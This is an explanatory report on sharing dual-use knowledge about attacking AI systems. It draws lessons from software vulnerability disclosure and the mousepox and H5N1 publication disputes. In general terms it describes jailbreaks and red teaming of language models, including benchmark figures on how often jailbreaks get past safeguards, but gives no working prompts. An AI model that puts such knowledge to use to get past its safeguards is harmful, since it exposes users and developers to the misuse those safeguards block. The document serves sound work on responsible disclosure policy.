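# How Researchers, the Public and Regulators Share Dual-Use Knowledge About Attacking AI Systems

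## What is shared, with whom, and why detail matters

Adversarial knowledge about artificial intelligence (AI) is knowledge of how to misuse an AI system or make it fail. Companies, universities, government bodies and hobbyists gather it by deliberately attacking AI systems, often to make them safer. The knowledge is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both protection and harm. A description of how someone got round a chatbot's defences can help a developer repair them, but it can also help a stranger get round them. Researchers in software security and biology faced this problem long before AI researchers, who adopted many of their customs and some of their disputes.

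The systems in question are mostly large language models, programs that produce text in reply to a written request (a prompt). Developers fit them with safeguards to stop them from giving dangerous help. A safeguard may be a refusal trained into the model or a separate filter that checks inputs or outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put hazardous requests to eight models for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, and got unsafe replies 11.08% of the time. When they combined the same requests with known jailbreaks, the share rose to 18.65%.

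Red teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, when it modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which Feffer and colleagues found too vague to settle who should test, what they should test for, and what should happen to the results. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), large developers usually have in-house and outside specialists probe a model before its release, then condense the findings into a system card, a public document about the model. Someone has to decide how much detail from the findings to include in the card.

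### Six levels of detail

A tester can report the same finding in very different amounts of detail. Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends crime novels, with a filter to block replies that give away endings. If the filter fails, the worst outcome is a spoiled book. A tester discovers that the filter relies on a list of titles that staff update on Sunday nights, so novels bought during the week are unprotected until then.

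| Level | What the tester tells | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | The chatbot sometimes gives away endings | A reason to look, and to warn readers | Assurance that a search will pay |
| Its general class | The filter has gaps in its coverage | The right component to inspect, also at other libraries | A much smaller area to search |
| Success rates | The attack worked in 41 of 50 tries | A measure of urgency, and a baseline for judging a repair | An estimate of whether the effort is worthwhile |
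| The method | New novels are missing from the list until Sunday | Enough to design the repair: update the list on arrival | Enough to write questions of one's own |
| A working attack | The exact questions, with a script that sends them | A way to reproduce the fault and to retest after the repair | Success without any understanding |
| The harmful output | The endings themselves | Proof that the replies were real and complete | The prize itself, which no repair can take back |

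The first three levels give a conceptual account. Readers learn that a weakness exists and something about why, but cannot yet exploit it. The last two levels give operational detail: the prompts, code, parameters or outputs that let someone repeat an attack. The method does not fit neatly into either category. In the library example, one sentence about Sunday nights is all anyone needs, but a specialist may need weeks to use the method behind an attack on a large model. Length and technical tone are poor guides to how much of what an attacker needs is already in a publication, a property Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call sufficiency in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

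Redaction is one way to keep published examples conceptual. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a paper on models that write out their reasoning, follows a protocol that removes procedures, materials and bypass steps from its printed examples. The examples keep the model's name, the type of failure and enough context for a reader to recognise what went wrong.

The level of detail that helps attackers depends on their skill. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but could not discover it alone. An insight helps strong teams that had missed it, but finished code mostly helps weaker teams, since a strong team can rebuild the code from the paper. Leaving out the code raises the barrier to misuse only temporarily, because a publication often prompts further work that lowers it again. *Reducing malicious use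 of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes the composition problem, in which two pieces of research that look harmless separately become dangerous together.

Attackers can use success rates to find the weakest target. Maple and colleagues publish an overall grade for each model but pool the results for each type of hazard across all eight models. They withhold the separate figures for each model because they cannot yet give them proper margins of error. Even after that, they expect to keep pooling the results for indiscriminate weapons.

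Extra detail doesn't always help defenders as much as it helps attackers. The endings do little to help the librarian repair the filter, but they are needed to check whether the attack worked. StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark that Maple and colleagues discuss, argues that simple success counts overstate an attack's effectiveness when the model stops refusing but offers little of use. A few trusted people can check the endings without anyone else seeing them.

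### Information hazards, and why "it works" is already a hint

The first level contains no instructions, so it may seem safe to tell anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave reasons to doubt this. He defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Four of his types matter for attacks on AI:

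- A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The library's counterparts are the script and the endings.
- An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a prepared person can work out without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb.
- An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to especially potent ideas or data, even ones already in the open literature.
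- A template hazard lies in an example that others can imitate. Bostrom has in mind bad role models, and ways of organising work that a competitor might copy. A report on how a group of attackers divided up its work could be a hazard of this kind, and cutting the prompts out of it would not help much.

Bostrom catalogues the harms that information can cause, without assessing how common or serious they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. His catalogue can help a tester see what could go wrong, but it doesn't settle whether to publish.

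Two of his observations explain why merely stating that an attack works can guide attackers. First, just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to try to replicate it and succeed. Second, there are countless ways of doing harm, so anyone who points to a promising area shortens an adversary's search.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the library's filter could have a hole in any of ten places, each place takes six hours to test, and an attacker values success at 100 hours of work. He thinks there is a 10% chance that a hole exists at all. A full search would take him about 57 hours on average (60 if there is no hole, 33 if there is one) for an expected return of 10 hours, so it isn't worth his time. Once the tester announces that a hole exists, even without giving instructions, the expected search time falls to 33 hours and the return rises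 to 100, which makes the search worthwhile. If the tester also names the class of hole, the attacker has only one place to test, which takes six hours.

How much a statement gives away therefore depends on what attackers already believe. Researchers have published jailbreaks of language models for years, so news that one more model has some weakness will change few attackers' plans. Attackers learn more from a statement that a universal jailbreak exists for a named safeguard. Similarly, Shevlane and Dafoe note that warning defenders is redundant when they already know of the problem.

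Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. Suppression can also deprive defenders of the public attention they need. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of voice cloning, in which software imitates a person's voice. Talking to the press about its use in fraud may give criminals the idea, but telephone companies may not make it harder to fake a caller's number until the public is worried.

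### Who needs to know what

The affected developer can use the most detail because its engineers have to reproduce a fault before they can repair it, which usually takes the exact inputs, the model version and the replies. For *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, the researchers sent affected companies structured records of prompts and replies with a description of the mechanism. Maple and colleagues would give developers only the general failure mechanism and the safety property it affects. They would withhold the test prompts because a developer could use them to tune a model to pass the test without making it more robust. Withholding prompts suits a benchmark, which has to remain a valid test, but developers usually need the prompts to repair a reported flaw.

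Other developers may have the same fault without knowing it. To examine their own models, they need to know the class of fault and probably the method, but they can often do without a script written for someone else's product. Some of what they would have to exchange is sensitive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an "area of mutual interest", but adds that methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. If a model has open weights, anyone can download its parameters and nobody can recall them. The original developer cannot repair those copies, so the people who run them also need to know about the fault.

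Researchers need the method and the evidence behind the numbers to check the claim and build defences. Maple and colleagues reserve the attack set, the replies and the scoring records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, who can then verify the claim without relying on a developer's word.

Members of the public seldom fix flaws, but they can stop relying on a product for some task. The first three levels are enough for that, provided people also learn what the testers left out. Feffer and colleagues want reports to name the risk areas that a team knowingly did not test. Warnings don't always help, though. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of identity, and telling them to stop burdens them without giving them a good substitute.

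A regulator has to judge whether a weakness calls for intervention, and a shocking transcript is weak evidence that it does. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* notes that red-team reports rarely measure what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools such as a search engine, so readers can't tell how much the model added. For *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts. They found that without standard methods of risk assessment, regulators have to rely on qualitative descriptions and competing approaches. They list tiered disclosure, in which different readers receive different amounts of detail, among the conditions for progress.

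### Ways to handle a finding

Anyone who holds a finding has to decide what to release, when, and to whom. Ovadya and Whittlestone call these content, timing and distribution.

In full publication, the tester releases everything to everyone at once. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, more or less did this in 2022 when it released a dataset of 38,961 red-team attacks. Feffer and colleagues, who describe the release, say its purpose was to help others test their own models.

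Coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, restricts when a finding is published. The finder tells the affected developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. The period of secrecy in between is called the embargo. The library's staff would get the script today, and the town would read about Sunday nights once the staff had changed their routine. The practice comes from software security, where a repair often takes only weeks and spreads quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe caution that many misuses of AI have no such repair, which weakens the case for publishing when the embargo ends.

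Staged release means publishing a model or a finding in steps, with time between steps to observe the effects, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The publisher can schedule the steps in advance or hold them until a particular event, such as another group publishing the same thing.

Controlled access restricts a model, dataset or method to approved people or certain uses. *Unvalidated Trust* combines this with coordinated disclosure. The public gets sanitised prompts, scoring rules and summary figures, while peer reviewers and affected companies can see full transcripts in confidence. The researchers can also give them a cryptographic commitment, a digital seal that later shows whether anyone has altered the restricted files.

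The last option is silence, where the finder tells nobody outside their own organisation. Silence protects people only until someone else finds the flaw, and in the meantime outsiders can't check the finder's reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, warn that restriction can concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy groups, and that laboratories may use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses that suspicion with a procedure in which a committee decides on each restriction. Its members, who include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and an outside expert, sign an entry in a public log under their own names.

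One advantage of silence over the alternatives is that the finder can still disclose later. Maple and colleagues treated each disclosure decision as irreversible, since nobody can recall published results, and judged the material by its worst realistic harm instead of the harm they expected. This is a fair argument for waiting in doubtful cases, but a weak one if attackers are already using the flaw.

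## How software security came to disclose flaws, 1988 to 2025

A vulnerability is a programming mistake that lets an outsider run commands, read private files or crash a machine. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is the correction that the vendor (the company or project behind the software) sends to users. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether someone who finds a vulnerability should keep quiet until the patch is out.

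### From private reports to public mailing lists

Early on, people who found software flaws usually told only the vendor or a few trusted colleagues. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted much of the early internet, and the administrators fighting it had no central place to exchange information. The US Defense Department's research agency then funded a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which became the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). People could now report flaws to a neutral body. CERT/CC passed each report to the vendor and later published an advisory with a link to any available patch and enough technical information for users to protect themselves.

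Vendors still controlled the timing, and some finders lost patience. During the 1990s, they began posting details of flaws to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with exploit code, whether or not a patch existed. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that vendors have little reason to spend money on flaws their customers have never heard of, and that publicity gives them one. Attackers may also already know of a flaw, in which case secrecy mainly stops users from defending themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature.

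Opponents replied that most users don't read security mailing lists, so a posting informs the attackers who do while ordinary users have no patch to install. Rushed patches can also be faulty. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) cites a study that found new bugs in over 10% of security patches. It also notes that both camps mostly agree that disclosure brings more attacks. Supporters of full disclosure count on the prospect of attacks to make vendors hurry. The camps disagree about whether faster patches are worth the extra attacks, and early research didn't settle the question. One study the paper mentions concluded that disclosure makes software more secure, while another, with less data, couldn't find strong evidence of that.

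Google's experience supports the side that wants faster disclosure. For more than a decade before the company set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came.

Publicizing a flaw only helps, though, if someone can act on the information. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and apartment buildings in 2003. Owners could remove the weakness only by giving up master keys, which was expensive and inconvenient. Software flaws are usually much easier to repair.

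The obvious compromise between permanent secrecy and instant publication is to publish after a fixed delay. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models this with a social planner, who sets the period of secrecy, and a vendor, who decides how fast to patch in response. Neither extreme is best in this model. The planner does better by setting a period short enough that the vendor patches sooner. CERT/CC had already moved in this direction in 2000, when it began publishing vulnerabilities by default 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch was available.

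### A coordinated disclosure, step by step

Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain picture can crash a photo-reading component, in a way that might let an attacker take over the phone. One vendor writes the component and six phone makers build it into their products. A coordinated disclosure would then run roughly as follows:

1. The researcher sends the vendor a report with the affected version, an explanation and usually a proof of concept, a file or short program that triggers the fault. She also gives the date on which she intends to publish. If the vendor has no contact address or doesn't answer, she can turn to CERT/CC.
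2. The vendor's engineers reproduce the fault and confirm it. They may instead decide that it is no security problem, or that they won't fix it.
3. Someone, usually the vendor, gives the flaw a severity score, which helps decide how soon engineers will work on it.
4. The embargo runs. The vendor may bring in the phone makers if they agree to keep quiet too.
5. The vendor writes and tests a fix. The researcher often checks it, since a first patch may be incomplete or introduce another flaw.
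6. An authorised body assigns the flaw an identifier. It often reserves the number during the embargo and fills in the description later.
7. The vendor releases the patch with an advisory that names the affected versions and explains what users should do. The researcher publishes her own account on the same day or after an agreed interval.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate a flaw's severity, on a scale from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how hard the attack is with how much damage it does. An assessor asks whether the attacker can work over a network, needs an account or depends on a victim's action, then rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The photo flaw might score 8.8, or "high", because an attacker could send the picture from anywhere without an account and gain full control, but the victim would have to open it. The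 base score doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, so a severe flaw in rarely used software can outscore a moderate one that criminals exploit every day.

The identifier comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. For example, CVE-2010-2568 refers to a Windows flaw that the Stuxnet worm exploited. The number contains only a year and a serial number, so it doesn't help an attacker by itself, but a vendor, an antivirus company and a hospital's administrator can use it to be sure they mean the same flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and other data to CVE entries.

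This record has gaps. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* reports that CVE submissions rose by 32% in 2024 and that the database couldn't keep up. By March 2026 the database held 339,010 flaws. A separate US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited held 1,551, fewer than one in 200. The true share of exploited flaws must be higher, because the catalogue accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier, and cloud companies don't consistently request one when they can fix a flaw without customers having to act. Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would issue identifiers for critical cloud flaws, but each company decides which flaws are critical.

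The six phone makers are the hardest part of the example because all of them need the fix, and every additional company that knows about the flaw could leak it. CERT/CC used to coordinate such cases largely by separate emails. In 2020 it opened the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform where the finder, CERT/CC and all the affected vendors can join one case, read the same report and discuss a common date. Project Zero normally refuses to share reports with third parties. When it shared them under embargo, it found a higher risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Its refusal to share makes leaks less likely, but a phone maker may learn of the flaw only when the component's vendor chooses to tell it.

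### Deadlines and the 2025 change

Google's Project Zero gives a vendor 90 days from the report to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if there is no patch. A vendor that commits to finishing soon after the deadline can have up to 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days, with at most three days' grace. If a vendor refuses to fix a reported flaw, Project Zero publishes at once. It reasons that a vendor who doesn't consider something a vulnerability can't expect others to keep it secret.

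Project Zero has twice changed when it publishes the details of a flaw that is patched early. Under the rule announced in Willis (2020), it published on day 90 regardless of when the patch came out, so a vendor that patched on day 20 left its users 70 days to install the update. Under the "90+30" rule in Willis (2021), if the vendor meets the 90-day deadline, Project Zero publishes 30 days after the patch to give users time to update. A patch on day 20 now leads to publication on day 50, and a patch on day 85 to publication on day 115. Project Zero sees little point in waiting much longer, because attackers study patches and quickly work out what the vendor repaired. Defenders seldom have the resources to do the same and depend more on the published details.

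A disclosure deadline can get most flaws patched sooner but make others public before they are patched, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each flaw has a 0.2% chance per day of being found by someone else. The chance that somebody has found it after *t* days is 1 − 0.998^*t*, which is about 16% after 90 days and 30% after 180. Now take 100 such flaws. Suppose that without a deadline, vendors patch them all on day 180, and by then others have found about 30. With a 90-day deadline, vendors patch 95 on day 90 and the finder publishes the other five unpatched. Others have found about 16 of the 95, so about 21 flaws are exposed instead of 30, but five of the 21 are now known to everyone. The deadline makes users worse off if a published flaw does more than about three times the harm of one that a single outsider has found.

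Project Zero replies that publishing a few unpatched flaws has a neutral short-term effect on what attackers can do. Its reports typically cover one link of an exploit chain, the series of flaws that an attacker must combine to take over a modern device. It argues that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually find another flaw to start from, and that a patch tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. This is plausible for the well-defended products that the team studies. It is less convincing for flaws that take little extra work to exploit, and Project Zero acknowledges that opportunistic attackers wait for those. A jailbreak written in plain English would also take little extra work to use.

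By 29 July 2025, Google's Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under its 90-day rule and published 95 of them without a patch, so 95.5% met the deadline, including those patched during the grace period. Of 1,927 flaws since February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 within the 14-day grace period. Google also extended the deadline in ten cases, including to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors. One vendor answered reports 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Google's own counts and there is no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the deadline and how much to a general improvement in vendors' security work.

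After the first vendor patches a flaw, users may still wait a long time for other companies to build the patch into their own products. Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". In the photo example, it is the time between the component vendor's fix and the phone makers' updates. Project Zero therefore began a trial on 29 July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. The phone makers then know to ask the vendor about a coming fix. Big Sleep, Google's project for finding flaws with AI, joined the trial.

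The announcement gives the lowest level of detail, only that a weakness exists. Willis calls it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", and argues that nobody should be surprised to hear of another flaw in complex software. Vendors that supply software directly to users get unwelcome attention and no benefit, but Willis says they account for a minority of the team's reports. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Bruce Schneier, who had taken part in the full-disclosure dispute since 2000, wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about the change.

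On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 25 open reports about Apple's image codecs, the software that decodes picture files. A single entry gives an attacker almost no information, but 25 suggest that the codecs are a good place to search for flaws, though skilled attackers probably knew that already. The tracker also reflects badly on Google, because five of the six reports past their deadline without a fix concerned its own Pixel phones and Android system. The tracker can't yet show whether the patch gap has narrowed, because most of the closed reports give "Unknown" as the date when the first user's device was protected.

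### What publication does to vendors and attackers

The case for deadlines rests on the claim that publicity makes vendors patch sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested this claim in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that published vulnerability data. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster. They also patched faster when CERT/CC had handled the flaw, perhaps because they communicated better with CERT/CC or valued its analysis. Open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies.

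Nobody assigned these flaws to public or private disclosure at random, so the comparison depends on how well the statistics adjust for differences between the two groups. The researchers published a journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), and made data available. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, plotted flaws from 2001 to 2003 and found that the publicly disclosed ones went unpatched for longer. One explanation is that finders tend to report dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first.

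The blog also presents a model that adjusts for severity, vendor and year. It estimates that patches took about 35% longer after a private report, or 63% longer in a revised version. The 35% seems to have the wrong sign, because a positive coefficient in this kind of model means that the patch arrives sooner, and the blog's average for private reports is positive. The effect also changes direction between 2001 and 2003, and the model explains little of the variation. The analysis is too weak to overturn the finding of Arora and colleagues, but it shows how much the answer depends on the adjustment.

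Faster patching is only half of the trade, since disclosure also informs attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, began with a simple model of an attacker's costs. Say he can launch *κ* attacks, gains *ρ* from each success, and pays *c* for each attempt plus a fixed cost *C*₀ to obtain the exploit. If a share *n* of computers has the flaw and a share *θ* of users has patched it, an attack is worthwhile when

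*κ*[*ρn*(1 − *θ*) − *c*] > *C*₀.

Disclosure lowers *C*₀, and more attackers learn that the flaw exists. It may also prompt users to take precautions, which lowers *n*. A patch raises *θ*, but attackers can study it to build an exploit, so it also lowers *C*₀. We can't predict from theory alone which effect will be larger.

The researchers therefore looked at 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, on which almost any traffic is suspicious. They matched the traffic to 328 randomly chosen vulnerabilities over nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. On average, patched flaws drew more attacks than flaws that were still secret or had been published without a patch. When a vendor patched a secret flaw, attacks jumped at once and later declined, probably because users installed the patch. So even the most careful disclosure, made on the day of the fix, gives attackers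 information, and its value depends on how fast users update. The sample was thin, however, because only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks. Honeypots also miss attackers who choose a particular victim, and those attackers are the most likely to know of a secret flaw.

Bilge and Dumitras, who both worked at the antivirus company Symantec, looked for those attackers by studying zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before its public disclosure. They searched Symantec's download records from 11 million real computers, covering February 2008 to March 2012, for malicious files that the company had linked to known flaws. If a file had appeared before the flaw's disclosure date, someone had probably been exploiting the flaw in secret.

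"Before We Knew It" (2012) identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose 2 to 100,000 times, and the number of different malicious files rose 183 to 85,000 times.

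Both sides of the old dispute can use these results. Attackers exploited the flaws for most of a year before defenders knew about them, so a finder who stays silent may be protecting an attack already under way. But most of those attacks were narrow, and after disclosure, attacks reached far more people. The exact size of the jump deserves little weight, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it, and Symantec could detect many of the files only once it knew about the flaw. Their method also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported. Because they selected flaws that attackers were already using, a finder can't use the 312-day figure to estimate the chance that hers is being exploited too. They also didn't compare disclosure before a patch with disclosure after one.

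*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* comes closer to the policy question by comparing flaws that went through full disclosure with flaws that went through a limited channel. Attacks spread faster after full disclosure, reached more of the target population and were more likely to begin on any given day. Course notes from Temple University, apparently on the same study, add that the total volume of attacks stayed the same but shifted to earlier in the flaw's life. If that is right, full disclosure does harm mainly by bringing attacks forward to a time when fewer computers have a patch, which favours telling the vendor first. None of this evidence shows that a 90-day deadline is better than one of 45 or 120 days.

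### Bug bounties and non-disclosure agreements

Deadlines work because the finder is free to publish. Bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, let vendors pay finders to give up that freedom. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in its web browser in 1995. Security firms later started paying for reports of flaws in other companies' products. Bilge and Dumitras describe two such programmes, HP's Zero Day Initiative and Verisign's iDefense, which paid up to $10,000 and used the information to build protective filters. Programmes of this kind handled 10% of the vulnerabilities disclosed between 2000 and 2007. By 2012 Google was offering up to $60,000 for an exploit against its Chrome browser.

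Vendors were competing with buyers who wanted flaws to stay unpatched. On the secretive but legal market for exploits, prices reached $250,000, and some buyers paid in instalments that stopped if the vendor released a patch. Sellers therefore had a financial reason not to tell the vendor. With a bounty, the report at least goes to people who can fix the flaw.

A bounty also changes the finder's legal position. A researcher who emails a vendor uninvited has promised nothing and can set her own deadline for publication, but many bounty programmes pay only if the finder agrees not to publish without the vendor's consent. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounties for many vendors, made such terms routine. They also offer private programmes, which admit researchers by invitation and may treat everything about the programme as confidential. AI companies later adopted much of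 this model for their own bounties.

Vendors want this secrecy because they are inviting strangers to attack their products, sometimes on systems that hold customers' data, and want to control what those strangers do with the results. A small company may also want to start with 20 researchers before inviting thousands. The terms can protect researchers too, by including a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith. Researchers are also free to turn down the money.

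The main objection to an open-ended agreement is that it again lets the vendor alone decide when the public hears of a flaw, which deadlines were meant to prevent. A vendor can pay a modest reward and postpone an expensive repair. It can also reject a report as invalid while the agreement still bars the finder from publishing, whereas Project Zero would publish the same report as soon as the vendor declined to fix it. Researchers can't always freely refuse the money, because those who stay outside the programme may also lose its legal protection.

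Secrecy also prevents other vendors from learning from a flaw. Independent cloud services can share a flaw because they use the same open-source component, but the Atlantic Council found no mechanism for checking whether a flaw in one company's platform also affects the others. Bounty programmes have no duty to report publicly. Google says its cloud programme paid out $3,574,399 in a year, but customers can't tell from that figure how long the flaws stayed open. A secrecy agreement that expires once the flaw is fixed or after a set number of days would meet most of these objections and still give the vendor time to fix it.

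## Dangerous findings in biology and chemistry, 2001 to 2026

An embargo on a software flaw normally ends when the vendor releases a patch. Biologists who discover how a microbe could become more dangerous often have no vendor to tell and no quick fix to wait for, since a new vaccine or drug can take years. They also have a strong custom of publishing their methods in full, so that others can repeat an experiment and challenge its result. For most of the period since 2001, they could in practice share a detail only with everyone or with no one.

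### Mousepox and the Fink report

In February 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published a paper by Australian scientists who wanted to control wild mice by making them infertile. They had altered mousepox, a mouse virus related to smallpox, and found to their surprise that the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is no danger to people, but some readers feared that someone would try to alter smallpox in the same way.

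The scientists had asked colleagues whether they should submit the paper. The journal received it in July 2000, and neither its reviewers nor its editors raised any concern about misuse, according to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). When concerns arose after publication, the editor-in-chief reviewed the decision and stood by it.

Some critics thought the journal should have cut the methods section or rejected the paper. The Research Council disagreed, arguing that the paper gave terrorists little technical help, because the techniques and several similar results were already published, and that it warned defenders that a vaccine alone might fail. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, are less sure. They think the paper supplied a fairly large part of what someone would need to make vaccine-resistant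 smallpox, and that this would be such a severe catastrophe that "raising the alarm" needs a stronger justification than usual. They also report that another research group at the same Australian institution considered the result predictable and the experiment unnecessary. If the result was predictable, the paper was less useful both to attackers and as a warning.

The Research Council's book became known as the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the National Academies committee that wrote it. The committee named seven classes of experiment that informed scientists should discuss before anyone carries them out or, failing that, before anyone publishes them in full detail. These are experiments that would:

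- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful drugs
- make a microbe more harmful, or a harmless one harmful
- help a microbe spread
- change the range of species it infects
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon

The Fink committee wanted most review to happen at the planning stage, because by the time scientists submit a paper they have often described the work to colleagues or at a conference. Local biosafety committees, which already checked genetic engineering projects, would look at proposals first and send the difficult ones to a national committee. For publication, the Fink committee relied on scientists and journals to govern themselves, with advice from a new national board. It thought vague official restrictions would scare people away from biodefence research, and that this was a bigger risk than the occasional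 publication of something dangerous.

The committee also endorsed the Reagan administration's 1985 principle that fundamental research should be as unrestricted as possible and that the government should classify anything it needed to control. It declined to support a middle category of "sensitive but unclassified" findings. The government did create the advisory board, as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2011 the board reviewed two papers that it wanted to put in such a middle category.

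### The H5N1 papers, 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu that people rarely catch. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes figures of 577 laboratory-confirmed human cases by January 2012, 340 of them fatal. The virus did not spread readily from person to person, but health officials worried that it might evolve to do so.

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his group had produced a form of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached much the same result with a different experiment. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

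Fouchier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark that *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* traces through the press coverage. The public therefore knew such a virus was possible before the board gave any advice, and only the operational detail was left to protect.

US officials asked the NSABB to review the manuscripts. The board had no legal power to stop or change them (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 it voted unanimously against full publication and recommended that the journals print the papers without the information needed to repeat the experiments (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* found no precedent for withholding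 the results of a publicly funded project at such a late stage because of dual-use risk.

The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need to know should still have the details. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan for the journals to publish redacted papers in March 2012 and for authorised researchers to receive the rest. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, would cooperate only if the government produced a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

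Nobody managed to build that channel. Its operator would have had to decide which flu laboratories and health ministries qualified, and many were in countries that would not accept an American official's ruling. The channel also needed a legal basis, but US policy had little provision for anything between classified and open research, and these papers were unclassified. The Dutch government tried to use export controls on Fouchier's work, which critics considered poorly suited to biology. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that the complexity of national and international law ruled out a quick solution. They preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full.

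In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to about a year. In March the NSABB looked at revised manuscripts and changed its mind. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

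The lasting change was to screen research at the funding stage. On 29 March 2012 the White House issued a policy on dual-use research (Holtcamp 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). It required funding agencies to review proposals that involved at least one of 15 dangerous microbes and toxins and at least one of seven kinds of experimental effect. In February 2013 the US health department added stricter conditions for funding certain H5N1 experiments, including that researchers expected to share the resulting information broadly. In effect, the government would not fund an experiment whose results were too dangerous to share, so a journal would not have to decide later whether to publish them. But Epstein notes that all these policies, through the 2024 version, cover only government-funded research.

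### Redact, publish or never do the experiment

The NSABB originally judged that the "significant potential for harm" in full publication outweighed the likely gains for vaccines, treatments or the monitoring of wild birds. With the full details, a malicious group would no longer have to make the discovery itself. The board worried less, at least at first, that well-meaning laboratories would repeat the work and have an accident.

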